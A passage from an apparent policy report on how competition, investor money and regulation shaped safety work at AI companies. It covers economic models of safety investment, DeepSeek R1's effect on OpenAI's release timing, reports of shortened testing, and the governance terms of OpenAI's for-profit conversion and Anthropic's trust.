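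In one of their examples, the cost constants and the revenue per unit of safety all equal 1. If the two companies split the revenue equally and face no regulation, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, bringing it to 0.5, and each earns a profit of 0.1875. If a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to ensure a safety level of 0.49, the developer can stop investing because the specialist must then provide all the safety itself. Safety falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's falls to about 0.005. Laufer and colleagues proved that, in the version of their model where safety is the only attribute, there is always some weak rule of this kind that backfires, as long as both companies receive part of the revenue.

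If regulation instead binds both companies, with minimum levels of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies could not have reached this result by a promise, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would gain from doing less than it had agreed. Regulation is therefore a commitment device, which is one reason a profit-seeking company might sincerely ask for it. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act place duties directly on developers, so they avoid the arrangement that backfires. A government that regulated hospitals and banks but not developers would run more risk of weakening the developers' safety teams.

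The backfiring result does not hold in every model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found that minimum standards never reduce safety investment, whichever side they bind. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier work's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

In Tsoy's model, one provider sells several competing companies access to an AI model. The companies could be travel agencies whose chatbot lowers their costs but occasionally gives customers wrong advice about cancellations, leading to fines or a damaged reputation. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then negotiates a fee, decides how much further safety training to pay for, and chooses how much to sell. More safety data reduces the cost of accidents, but with diminishing returns.

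The model represents competition by the number of agencies, m, and by γ, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily customers can switch between them. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. Part of its gain is therefore its rivals' loss, so the agencies spend more on safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise their joint profit. In Tsoy's formulas, a cost reduction is worth (2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ) times as much to the agency as to the industry. At γ = 0.5 this is 1.33 for two agencies and 2.33 for five. If accident costs halve whenever the amount of safety data doubles, the agencies choose about 15% more safety data than the industry optimum when there are two of them and 53% more when there are five.

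So competition among companies that buy AI generally pushes safety investment above the level that a cartel would choose, but adding another buyer can lower total investment when there are few buyers and raise it when there are many. Each additional buyer reduces the profits of all the others, and with them the amount that is worth spending on safety. It also gives the provider another customer who benefits from the same upstream training.

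The provider, whose position is closer to that of OpenAI or Anthropic, may spend too little on safety because it receives only part of its customers' benefit through the fees it negotiates. Regulators can increase this spending by raising fines for accidents. But in the model, moving part of the existing liability from agencies to the provider has no effect on safety, since the provider passes the cost on in its fees. Adding new liability makes prevention more valuable but also reduces everyone's profits, and the first effect is larger only if further training can avoid most of the accidents.

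Tsoy's model disagrees most clearly with the race model about competition among developers. In the basic race model, more developers usually mean more danger. In an extension of Tsoy's model with several developers, competition lowers the fees they can charge but doesn't change how much they invest in safety. The results differ because Tsoy assumes that safety training requires money but no extra time, so no developer loses a market by releasing late, and that no developer can drive the others out. Tsoy also assumes that the companies using the AI bear losses when it fails, whereas the harm from a biological weapon would fall mostly on people who aren't the developer's customers. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

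Both models may therefore be right about different kinds of safety work. Competition should favour work on failures that customers notice and would pay to avoid, such as toxic or unreliable answers. It should discourage slow tests for dangers that fall on outsiders. If so, a frontier company could increase its total spending on safety while the staff who study catastrophic risks lose influence. A count of all safety staff would not show this change.

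### Competition, debt and earnings targets in other industries

Competition can weaken a safeguard that customers do not want, as vehicle emissions testing shows. Drivers want their cars to pass, while the people nearby breathe the exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million tests by more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Competition rewarded what the paying customer wanted, as it does in Tsoy's model, but here the customer wanted leniency. A safety evaluation that delays a popular AI model has a somewhat similar problem, because most of the people it protects are not waiting for the product.

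Evidence from American companies suggests that a shortage of money can make workplaces less safe. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched government injury records to company accounts from 2002 to 2009, with 43,721 yearly observations of 25,380 workplaces in 2,251 companies. They compared each workplace with itself over time and allowed for trends in its industry and state. When a company's debt relative to its assets rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the sample, injuries in the following year were 5.6% higher than average. Later debt did not predict earlier injuries, which makes it less likely that accidents were causing the debt. The effect was larger than earlier estimates of how much an inspection with a penalty changes injury rates, although one inspection and one standard deviation of debt are not equivalent amounts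 of regulation and capital.

Badly run companies might both borrow too much and injure their workers, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three changes in companies' cash that had nothing to do with safety.

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, a windfall for those that had such profits.
- The financial crisis of 2007–2008 hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due at that moment.
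- Changes in the oil price altered the cash available to workplaces that did not produce oil but belonged to oil companies.

The three tests use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in exposed workplaces with the change in similar, less exposed ones. The estimates imply that one standard deviation of extra cash flow lowers injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. The crisis test is weakened by the fact that injury rates in the two groups were already moving differently beforehand, and the oil test by covering exposed workplaces at only 19 companies. But different companies were exposed in each test, so a single hidden factor is unlikely to have produced all three results.

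The proposed explanation is that returns on safety spending come slowly and are hard to measure, so managers who are short of cash cut it early. AI safety teams probably face the same problem. If the finding applies directly to AI, record fundraising should have helped safety staff, except at any company that raised billions but was still short of money because it had promised even more for data centres.

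A boom also makes it more expensive to stop work. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) separated this effect from that of extra cash by studying American metal mines, whose managers do not control world prices. When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries and violations of safety rules increased substantially, because every hour spent on safety cost more in lost output. When a mine received extra cash without a rise in the metal's price, injuries fell. Most of the AI boom resembles the rise in metal prices, since it brings in money and makes delay more expensive at the same time. In the mines, the cost of delay generally had the larger effect.

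Pressure to meet investors' expectations can make workplaces less safe even at companies with enough cash. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably, because a company that only just reaches its target is more likely to have strained to get there. The sample had 35,350 yearly observations of workplaces at 868 companies between 2002 and 2011. Injury rates were about 12% higher at the companies that had only just reached the forecast. These companies had also increased workloads and made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. The causal claim is weaker than that of the mining study because there was no outside shock, so some unmeasured difference between the companies could explain part of the gap.

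The study's most useful result for AI is that the link between earnings targets and injuries was weaker in some settings. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), a summary of the study, lists three: highly unionised industries, states where injuries led to higher compensation costs, and companies with many government contracts, which can lose the right to bid if their safety record is poor. In each, managers had a more immediate reason to care about injuries. Capital pressure therefore did less damage where law or organised workers made accidents expensive. By analogy, we would expect the federal retreat to have hurt safety staff most at the AI companies under the greatest pressure from investors, and hardly at all at a company with patient owners.

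Not all financial oversight reduces safety. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that injuries and illnesses rose after companies broke the terms of their loans and lenders stepped in to demand savings. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that companies followed by more stock analysts had fewer injuries, and this relationship was stronger where internal governance was weak. Managers also discussed safety more often on earnings calls when more analysts were present. A stock market listing could therefore expose an AI company to earnings targets that put pressure on safety work, but also to outsiders who ask about that work. Analysts can compare companies' injury rates, but no comparable figure exists for the risks of a frontier model.

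### What these studies had that AI lacks

Researchers could separate the causes in these industries partly because they had thousands of workplaces to compare, whereas there are only five companies in the best-known frontier group. Suppose the federal retreat had mattered more to two of the five, and safety staff then lost the most influence at exactly those two. There are ten ways to choose two companies from five, so this match would occur by chance one time in ten. The usual standard of statistical evidence allows a chance of one in twenty, so even a perfect match would not meet it.

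The older studies could also measure harm, because American employers must log every injury that needs more than first aid and show the log to inspectors. No official body counts how often AI companies refuse requests for more testing, and the worst accidents that safety staff try to prevent have not happened. SB 53's requirement to report serious incidents may eventually produce a partial record, but it began only in 2026, so it won't allow a comparison with the years before the federal retreat.

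AI has also had no outside shock comparable to a change in the oil price, which no factory manager caused. The federal retreat was partly a response to foreign competition and pressure from industry, so the companies it affected had helped to bring it about. AI companies also react to one another. One may shorten its tests because a rival has brought forward a launch, whereas a factory in Ohio does not skip safety training because an oil company's factory in Texas has done so. An AI company can therefore change its behaviour even if no new rule or investor directly affects it, which makes it a poor guide to what other companies would have done without those rules or investors.

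## Did the DeepSeek shock speed up releases at the expense of safety work?

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. American AI companies had no control over the timing, so the release is the closest thing their industry has had to an outside shock. It could have reduced the influence of safety staff by pushing a company to launch models earlier than planned and to cut its tests to do so. There is some evidence that OpenAI hurried, but almost none that connects shorter tests to R1.

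### A cheap rival with open weights

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in writing before answering. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) said R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, coding and reasoning. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens (fragments of words) that customers sent to R1 and $2.19 per million that R1 wrote. It also published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, under a licence that let anyone copy, change and sell it. Customers could therefore run R1 on their own machines without paying DeepSeek, and DeepSeek could never recall the copies they had downloaded.

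OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money by selling access to models whose weights they keep secret. They now faced a free rival to o1, DeepSeek's R1, which its maker claimed to have built with far less money and far fewer Nvidia chips (Goldman, 2025, *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source*). DeepSeek had trained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, at about 180,000 chip-hours per trillion, which comes to 2.66 million chip-hours, or roughly $5.3 million at $2 an hour. The research group Epoch AI found these figures plausible and, if anything, high for a model of that design. But they cover a single training run, not salaries, failed experiments or the further training that turned the base model into R1.

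Investors took a week to react. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost close to $600 billion in value, the biggest one-day loss in US history according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. The Nasdaq fell 3.1%, yet most American stocks rose that day, according to the Milwaukee Independent. The shock was therefore specific to AI, not a response to bad news about the wider economy.

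### OpenAI's launches after R1

That evening Sam Altman praised R1 on X, promised better models and added, "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a small, cheap reasoning model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) cites a Wired report that OpenAI had brought the release forward because of R1.

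OpenAI's public schedule makes it unlikely that DeepSeek changed the release date by much. In December, Quartz reported the original plan, and the programmer Simon Willison recorded OpenAI's request for outside testers. Windows Central (2025) reproduced Altman's post of 17 January, and BGR reported his later promises about access.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI previews o3-mini and the larger o3, invites outside safety testers, and plans to launch o3-mini around the end of January |
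| 4 January 2025 | A near-final o3-mini enters a public contest to break its safeguards |
| 10 January | Applications from outside testers close |
| 17 January | Altman thanks the testers, says the version is final and expects to launch in "a couple of weeks" |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 23 January | Altman promises o3-mini to users who pay nothing |
| 26 January | Altman promises subscribers to the Plus plan 100 queries a day |
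| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall 17%; Altman promises to bring releases forward |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini, with 150 queries a day for Plus subscribers |

The launch came exactly two weeks after Altman's post of 17 January. If Wired's sources were right, OpenAI may have privately let the date slip, then returned to the public one because of R1. In that case, R1 probably brought the launch forward by a matter of days. R1 more plausibly affected what OpenAI offered, since the free access and higher limits came after 20 January. Offering these takes more computing capacity but does not require shorter tests.

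Much of the outside testing also came before R1. OpenAI (2025) says in o3-mini's system card, the safety report that accompanies a launch, that the public contest began on 4 January. Attacks on o3-mini succeeded 3.6% of the time, about as often as on its predecessor o1-mini but nearly twice as often as on o1. A tester who applied on the last day had at most a week before Altman declared the version final. That was still before R1's release, so if the time was too short, R1 was not the reason.

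R1 could still have led OpenAI to shorten its testing in the last two weeks before the launch. According to the card, outside experts attacked the near-final version, while OpenAI ran most of its other evaluations on the final one, so some of that work probably fell between 17 and 31 January. Without the dates of those evaluations, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone shortened them. The Safety Advisory Group rated the model's overall risk as medium, the highest level at which OpenAI's rules then allowed a release, so the launch did not break those rules. Someone may have asked for another week in late January, and R1 may have made a refusal more likely, but no public evidence of such a request has emerged.

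OpenAI released the larger o3 later than planned. It had meant to release the model shortly after o3-mini, but in February Altman folded it into the future GPT-5, citing the complexity of the company's product range (TweakTown, *Sam Altman backpedals on release of o3, shortly after de-hyping 'superintelligence' claims*). On 4 April he reversed this and said that o3 would come out "after all" (Reuters, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Going To Release O3 And O4-Mini*, 2025), and OpenAI released it in mid-April.

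Some customers had already been using o3 through deep research, a tool released in early February that writes long reports from web searches. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, criticised OpenAI for rating the model behind the tool as medium risk while only promising a system card. Deep research is a better candidate than o3-mini for a product launched before its safety work was done, but OpenAI may have finished its tests before it finished the report, and only the timing suggests a link to DeepSeek.

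OpenAI took six months to make its clearest response to DeepSeek, a release of models with open weights. On the day o3-mini came out, Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI would keep "less of a lead" than in previous years and had been on the wrong side of history about openness, but that a new open-source strategy was not its highest priority, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). OpenAI released the open models in August, a change that Fortune's *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025) links to the many Chinese models that followed R1. Altman had postponed the launch in July, writing on X that the company needed time for additional safety tests. So the product most directly connected to DeepSeek got more time for testing. Safety staff have an unusually strong argument for delaying such a release, because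 a company can't recall weights after publishing them.

### The April 2025 report on testing time

The best-known evidence of shorter tests is the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), published ten weeks after o3-mini's release. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the article relied on eight people familiar with the matter. They said OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to evaluate new models, with fewer resources than before. Some people testing o3 had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, one source recalled that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

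The complaint also concerned which tests OpenAI ran. To learn how much a determined criminal could get out of a model, testers can train it further on a dangerous subject and then measure what it can do. This takes custom data, outside experts and time. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays the finding that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The o3-mini safety report mentioned a result for GPT-4o, but none for a newer model. A former technical employee also criticised testing an intermediate version of a model and then releasing a later one.

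OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster, that the intermediate versions were nearly identical to the released ones, and that no common standard requires the extra training. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation may address the complaint about short testing times, but not the one about extra training, because that training depends on scarce experts.

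The eight insiders apparently did not blame DeepSeek for OpenAI's cuts to safety testing. The Decoder and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* both name Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI wanted to keep up with. Windows Central mentions DeepSeek, but apparently as its own background to the story. It also quotes a person familiar with o3's testing, who gave a simpler reason: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". If DeepSeek's R1 had been the main cause, at least some of the insiders would probably have named it, since it had come out less than three months earlier.

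City AM quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complaining that no law made companies tell the public what their models could do, and that all of them were in a rush. The lack of such a law may have left companies free to rush, but it cannot explain why they rushed more in 2025, since there was no such law under Biden either.

The comparison with GPT-4 does not show when the tests became shorter, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and the change could have happened at any point in the next two years. OpenAI had already hurried the tests of GPT-4o in May 2024. Wired's sources said OpenAI had also traded some "experimental rigor" for speed with o1, which it launched in September 2024. The gap in misuse testing also seems to be older than R1, because The Decoder lists o1 among the models whose performance after extra training was unknown.

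TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR, an independent group that tests frontier models, had less time with o3 than with o1. If so, at least one cut in testing time came between late 2024 and April 2025, but those months also included the election and the overlapping changes of January 2025. Not all testers seem to have been limited to "days", since METR had access to an earlier version of o3 three weeks before release, according to Architecture & Governance's *Safety Versus Profits*.

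### Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic

Other companies published less about safety that spring. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, apparently breaking promises it had made to the US government and at international summits (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google published the report weeks later, and an AI governance expert called it "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). According to Architecture & Governance, Meta's report on Llama 4 was vague and xAI had still published none for Grok 3.

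Meta had reason to worry about R1 because open weights were the main attraction of its own Llama models, and Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* lists it among the companies that R1 alarmed. A thin or late report is weak evidence about the tests themselves. Competition between the companies could explain these lapses, but so, equally well, could a belief that Washington would no longer hold them to promises they had made under Biden. Neither made the lapses unavoidable, since Anthropic faced the same rival and the same government and still published a system card with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025.

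DeepSeek could also put slower pressure on safety staff at OpenAI. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax some requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. In December 2025 an expert panel gave DeepSeek, Meta and xAI grades of D or D- for safety, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got C+ or C, according to Fortune (2025).

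### The "code red" of December 2025

Google's Gemini 3, released in November 2025, topped the industry's leaderboards and gave OpenAI a second competitive shock. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, three years after Google declared one over ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told employees to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

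OpenAI also seems to have brought forward the launch of GPT-5.2. The Verge reported that the company had moved the release from later in December to the 9th, according to Sun (2025). The model came out on the 11th, at most 20 days earlier than planned. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red, according to *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025). Both accounts can be true, because a company needs months to develop such a model but can change its launch date quickly.

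The effect of competition is easier to isolate here than in January 2025, though not perfectly, because Trump signed his order against state AI laws on the day GPT-5.2 came out. But The Verge had reported the new launch date six days earlier, and the order removed no federal duty from OpenAI. OpenAI's executives may have expected the order, but that would not explain why they suddenly hurried two weeks after Gemini 3's success. Their fear of Gemini 3 was partly mistaken. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* (2025) reported that it hurt ChatGPT less than Altman had expected.

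A competitive shock can thus change a launch date without a new federal decision. It may or may not also shorten safety tests, because a company that has already finished them can launch early without compromising safety. By December 2025 the federal retreat was almost a year old, so the episode cannot show how OpenAI would have reacted to Gemini 3 under a government that threatened strict rules.

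### DeepSeek's effect in Washington

R1 may also have affected safety staff by changing federal policy. It cannot explain the revocation of Biden's order, which the Republicans had promised well before R1 came out. But it gave officials a concrete example to use when arguing that safety rules would help China overtake the United States. Trump called R1 "a wakeup call for our industries" but also a positive development, and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned, apparently about DeepSeek, that "they're now trying to get a leg up on us", as Axios reported. Three weeks later, *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (Goldman, 2025) described a "sudden, massive pivot" in the debate from AI safety to AI security.

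These remarks show that politicians noticed R1, but not that they changed any policy because of it. Trump was already committed to deregulation. R1 also strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China, and within days Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for tighter controls. R1 is therefore more likely to have hardened later measures, such as the AI Action Plan of July 2025, than to have started the federal retreat from regulation. Drafts that officials rewrote after January 2025 would be much better evidence than speeches, if they become public.

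Regulation may also affect how much competition weakens safety work. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that a lack of regulation had let competition trump safety precautions. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues would predict this.

If R1 did influence Washington, competition is a cause of the federal retreat as well as the main alternative explanation. Suppose a safety team lost four days of testing because R1 made its company hurry, and two more because officials dropped a planned rule in response to R1. R1 would then be responsible for all six days, and the decision to drop the rule for two of them. The same two days are in both figures, so the figures should not be added together. A government would need only the second figure to measure the effect of its own decision.

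The timing of a reaction helps to tell these two routes apart. Seven days after R1 came out, Altman promised to bring releases forward, which was too soon to be a response to any policy that R1 might have prompted. The shorter tests of April 2025 came late enough that either route could explain them.

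## Did investors' money and the for-profit conversion weaken safety staff?

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, was due to pay OpenAI a first $10 billion in mid-April 2025, within days of the Financial Times report on shorter safety tests. Money is therefore another possible cause of what happened at OpenAI that spring, alongside DeepSeek's R1 and the federal retreat. Investors could have weakened safety staff by demanding faster growth, or by insisting on a new legal structure that took power away from the people responsible for safety. The second is much easier to check, because the change of structure produced state agreements and investor announcements, while investors may demand growth only in private meetings.

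### The refund clause of October 2024

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their profits. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the business.

On 2 October 2024 OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reports that investors could ask for their money back if the company did not complete its shift to a for-profit structure within two years. Their investment was a kind of loan that would convert into a little over 4% of OpenAI's shares once the company met the conditions. If it missed the deadline, investors could also try to negotiate a larger stake, according to heise online's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co*.

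This was a serious threat at the time. CSET's *OpenAI Raises $6.6 Billion But Departures Point to Difficult Transition* reports that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. At that rate, the whole round would have covered about 16 months of losses. But investors had much less reason to use the refund right as the company's value rose. By the end of March 2025, SoftBank was valuing OpenAI at $260 billion before its own investment. An investor who took back the original sum would have given up a gain of roughly two thirds.

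The other known terms of the round did not mention safety staff either. Thrive Capital, which led it, could invest another $1 billion at the same valuation if OpenAI reached an undisclosed revenue goal, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain*. Reuters' *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* (2024) reported that OpenAI also asked investors not to fund five rivals. These included Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded, and Safe Superintelligence, the new company of Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team. This request was the most relevant to safety staff, because it could have made it harder for researchers worried about safety to leave and start a competitor. But it can't have hindered Anthropic much, since Anthropic raised $13 billion in a single round less than a year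 later.

The full contracts are private, so investors may have asked for unreported terms on tests or release dates. They do not seem to have minded much who ran the research, since they invested just after OpenAI's chief technology officer, chief research officer and a vice-president of research had left.

### SoftBank's $20 billion condition

SoftBank offered a much larger incentive. Its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) summarises an agreement of 31 March 2025 to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with $10 billion due in April and the rest in December. The total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its conversion, described as a "recapitalization of its economic waterfall", by the end of 2025, or in certain circumstances by early 2026. SoftBank planned to pass up to $10 billion of the full amount on to other investors.

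SoftBank's published condition concerned OpenAI's corporate structure, specifically the order in which investors and others take their share of profits, known in finance as a waterfall. It did not cover who should appoint OpenAI's directors or approve its releases.

That gap mattered because OpenAI changed its plan after signing. In December 2024 it had proposed taking control of the business away from the nonprofit, but in May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Under the published wording, either plan could satisfy SoftBank. So $20 billion probably depended on ending the old profit caps, but not on weakening the nonprofit's oversight of safety.

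SoftBank had reasons to want fast growth. It expected to fund the April payment with loans from Mizuho and other banks, and it told its shareholders that it wanted to benefit from OpenAI's growth. An investor in that position would probably dislike a long pause in releases. But no public document shows SoftBank objecting to a test or asking for an earlier launch.

### What two states obtained

OpenAI's conversion had to face review by the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Both states supervise charities, and OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit with charitable assets in California. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case meant "all of humanity". Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, opened her review on 9 October 2024, a week after OpenAI announced the funding round.

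OpenAI gave up its original plan after "engagement and prompting" from Jennings and California's Rob Bonta, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This is her office's account, and former employees and advocacy groups had also campaigned against the plan. The final terms are in Delaware's statement of 28 October 2025 and in an agreement OpenAI signed a day earlier with the California Attorney General (2025). OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit kept the power to remove its directors and the sole power to appoint them.

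On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that very powerful AI benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation, set out in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), to balance shareholders' interests with other interests. If three more weeks of tests would cost $20 million, Anthropic's directors, unlike OpenAI's, could weigh that loss to shareholders against the tests. OpenAI's directors could still argue that falling behind a less careful rival would harm the mission, and an outsider would struggle to prove that profit was the real motive.

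The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee gives this duty some practical force. A contract between the nonprofit and the corporation gives the committee an effective right of approval over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the corporation's board but may attend all board meetings and receives the information the corporation's directors regularly get.

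The committee's power to go beyond the thresholds could be especially useful to safety staff. Managers can normally answer a vague worry by pointing out that the model passed its tests. But if a tester at OpenAI sees a danger that no threshold covers, and the worry reaches the committee, the committee can in principle stop the launch.

Whether the conversion weakened oversight depends on what it is compared with. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, counts 20 concessions to the states. It calls the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but a significant downgrade from the old structure, in which the nonprofit controlled the management of the whole business. The committee already had its powers before the conversion, under a board decision of 15 September 2024 that OpenAI had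 not published when the critics wrote. The conversion made those powers harder to remove, because the nonprofit must now warn California before any material change to them.

OpenAI lost some earlier safeguards. It had reserved control of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level ability) for the nonprofit, but later dropped that provision. In its Charter, OpenAI promises that if a careful rival gets close to such a system first, it will stop competing with that rival and help it instead. The corporation adopted the Charter as its guiding principles but did not write this promise into its certificate of incorporation, so it is not legally binding.

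Not For Private Gain also criticizes the mission-only duty for not explicitly covering lobbying. Directors can therefore still consider profit when OpenAI decides whether to oppose a safety law, even though defeating the law would reduce the threat of regulation.

### Two boards with almost the same members

Critics worried mainly that the nonprofit would be supervising itself. When the conversion took effect, every director except Kolter sat on both boards, and the states required only one more exception within a year. If the shared directors are loyal mainly to the corporation, the nonprofit's power to appoint and dismiss them gives it very little control.

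The states relied on legal duties to manage this overlap. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, and the nonprofit's directors must act in support of the mission. On safety, both boards have the same duty, so a shared director who votes on a release faces no legal conflict. The overlap also predates the conversion, since one board was previously responsible for both the charity and the business. Senior executives must be available to California's attorney general at least quarterly, and Jennings warned that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

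This answers the legal objection better than the practical one. A director who spends most of the year thinking about sales and data centres may sincerely come to believe that whatever helps the company helps the mission. The nonprofit also has a lot of money at stake, since its 26% of the corporation was worth about $130 billion at the conversion, which implies a total value of $500 billion. It will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would value today's company at about $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain warned that this reward could bias the committee towards speed.

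Shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the nonprofit opposes a dismissal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. Such a dismissal is unlikely for now, but it would become more likely if new funding rounds or a stock market listing reduced the nonprofit's stake.

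Staffing may be the more immediate weakness. Part-time directors can't follow the work of thousands of employees, so the critics urged OpenAI to give the committee full-time staff and outside experts. Without them, the committee would depend largely on what OpenAI's employees choose to report, and it can't halt a release over a danger it doesn't know about. Since the 2026 reorganisation, no single head of Preparedness has been responsible for collecting information about such dangers.

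### How investors gave the states leverage

SoftBank's deadline gave the attorneys general more power over OpenAI. A dispute that ran past the deadline could have cost OpenAI $20 billion, even if the attorneys general never won a lawsuit. This is an inference from the incentives, since neither state document mentions SoftBank. The dates fit this inference. OpenAI reversed its plan for the nonprofit five weeks after signing with SoftBank and completed the conversion two months before the end of the year.

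OpenAI also had some leverage. The California agreement opens with passages about the thousands of jobs OpenAI had created in the state, and its first term is a promise to keep the headquarters there. An attorney general who demanded too much might have driven away a major employer. This risk may help explain why the states accepted boards that overlap so heavily.

Capital therefore affected regulation at OpenAI. Investors wanted a conversion, and the conversion gave state officials an opportunity to write safety duties into the company's structure while the federal government was withdrawing from regulation. In a hypothetical example, if investors' demand for growth cut safety staff's testing time before a typical launch by five days and the state agreement restored two, the full effect of capital would be a loss of three days. A researcher who held state regulation constant would report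 a loss of five, because state regulation is a mediator that partly offsets capital's direct effect.

This chain of events also could only have happened at a company that began as a charity. Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law, a form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation. It had dropped that status by May 2024, according to state records that CNBC reported in August 2025. xAI had been a for-profit company from the start, so it had no nonprofit assets for an attorney general to protect, and it gave up its public purpose without any comparable negotiation.

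The federal retreat is an unlikely explanation for the change, since xAI made it about six months before the presidential election. Investors' money is a more likely explanation because xAI raised $6 billion in the same month it made the change, but nobody has reported that an investor asked for it.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic raised money even faster than OpenAI and kept its public benefit status. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a $3.5 billion round in March 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion, and a $13 billion round that September at $183 billion. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, almost sixteen times the March 2025 figure. If large investments were enough to dismantle a company's safety governance, they should have done so at Anthropic.

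Anthropic's main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect four of its seven directors. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that existing trustees choose new ones, and that a special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. The trustees are separate from the board, so Anthropic avoids OpenAI's problem of directors supervising themselves.

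Investors without votes can still put pressure on a company. Several of Anthropic's shareholders also supply its chips or computing capacity, and their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner found no evidence in these contracts that a supplier had used such rights to pressure Anthropic. Google is unusual because it also competes with Anthropic through Google DeepMind, so a researcher could not cleanly separate the effects of capital from those of competition in its case.

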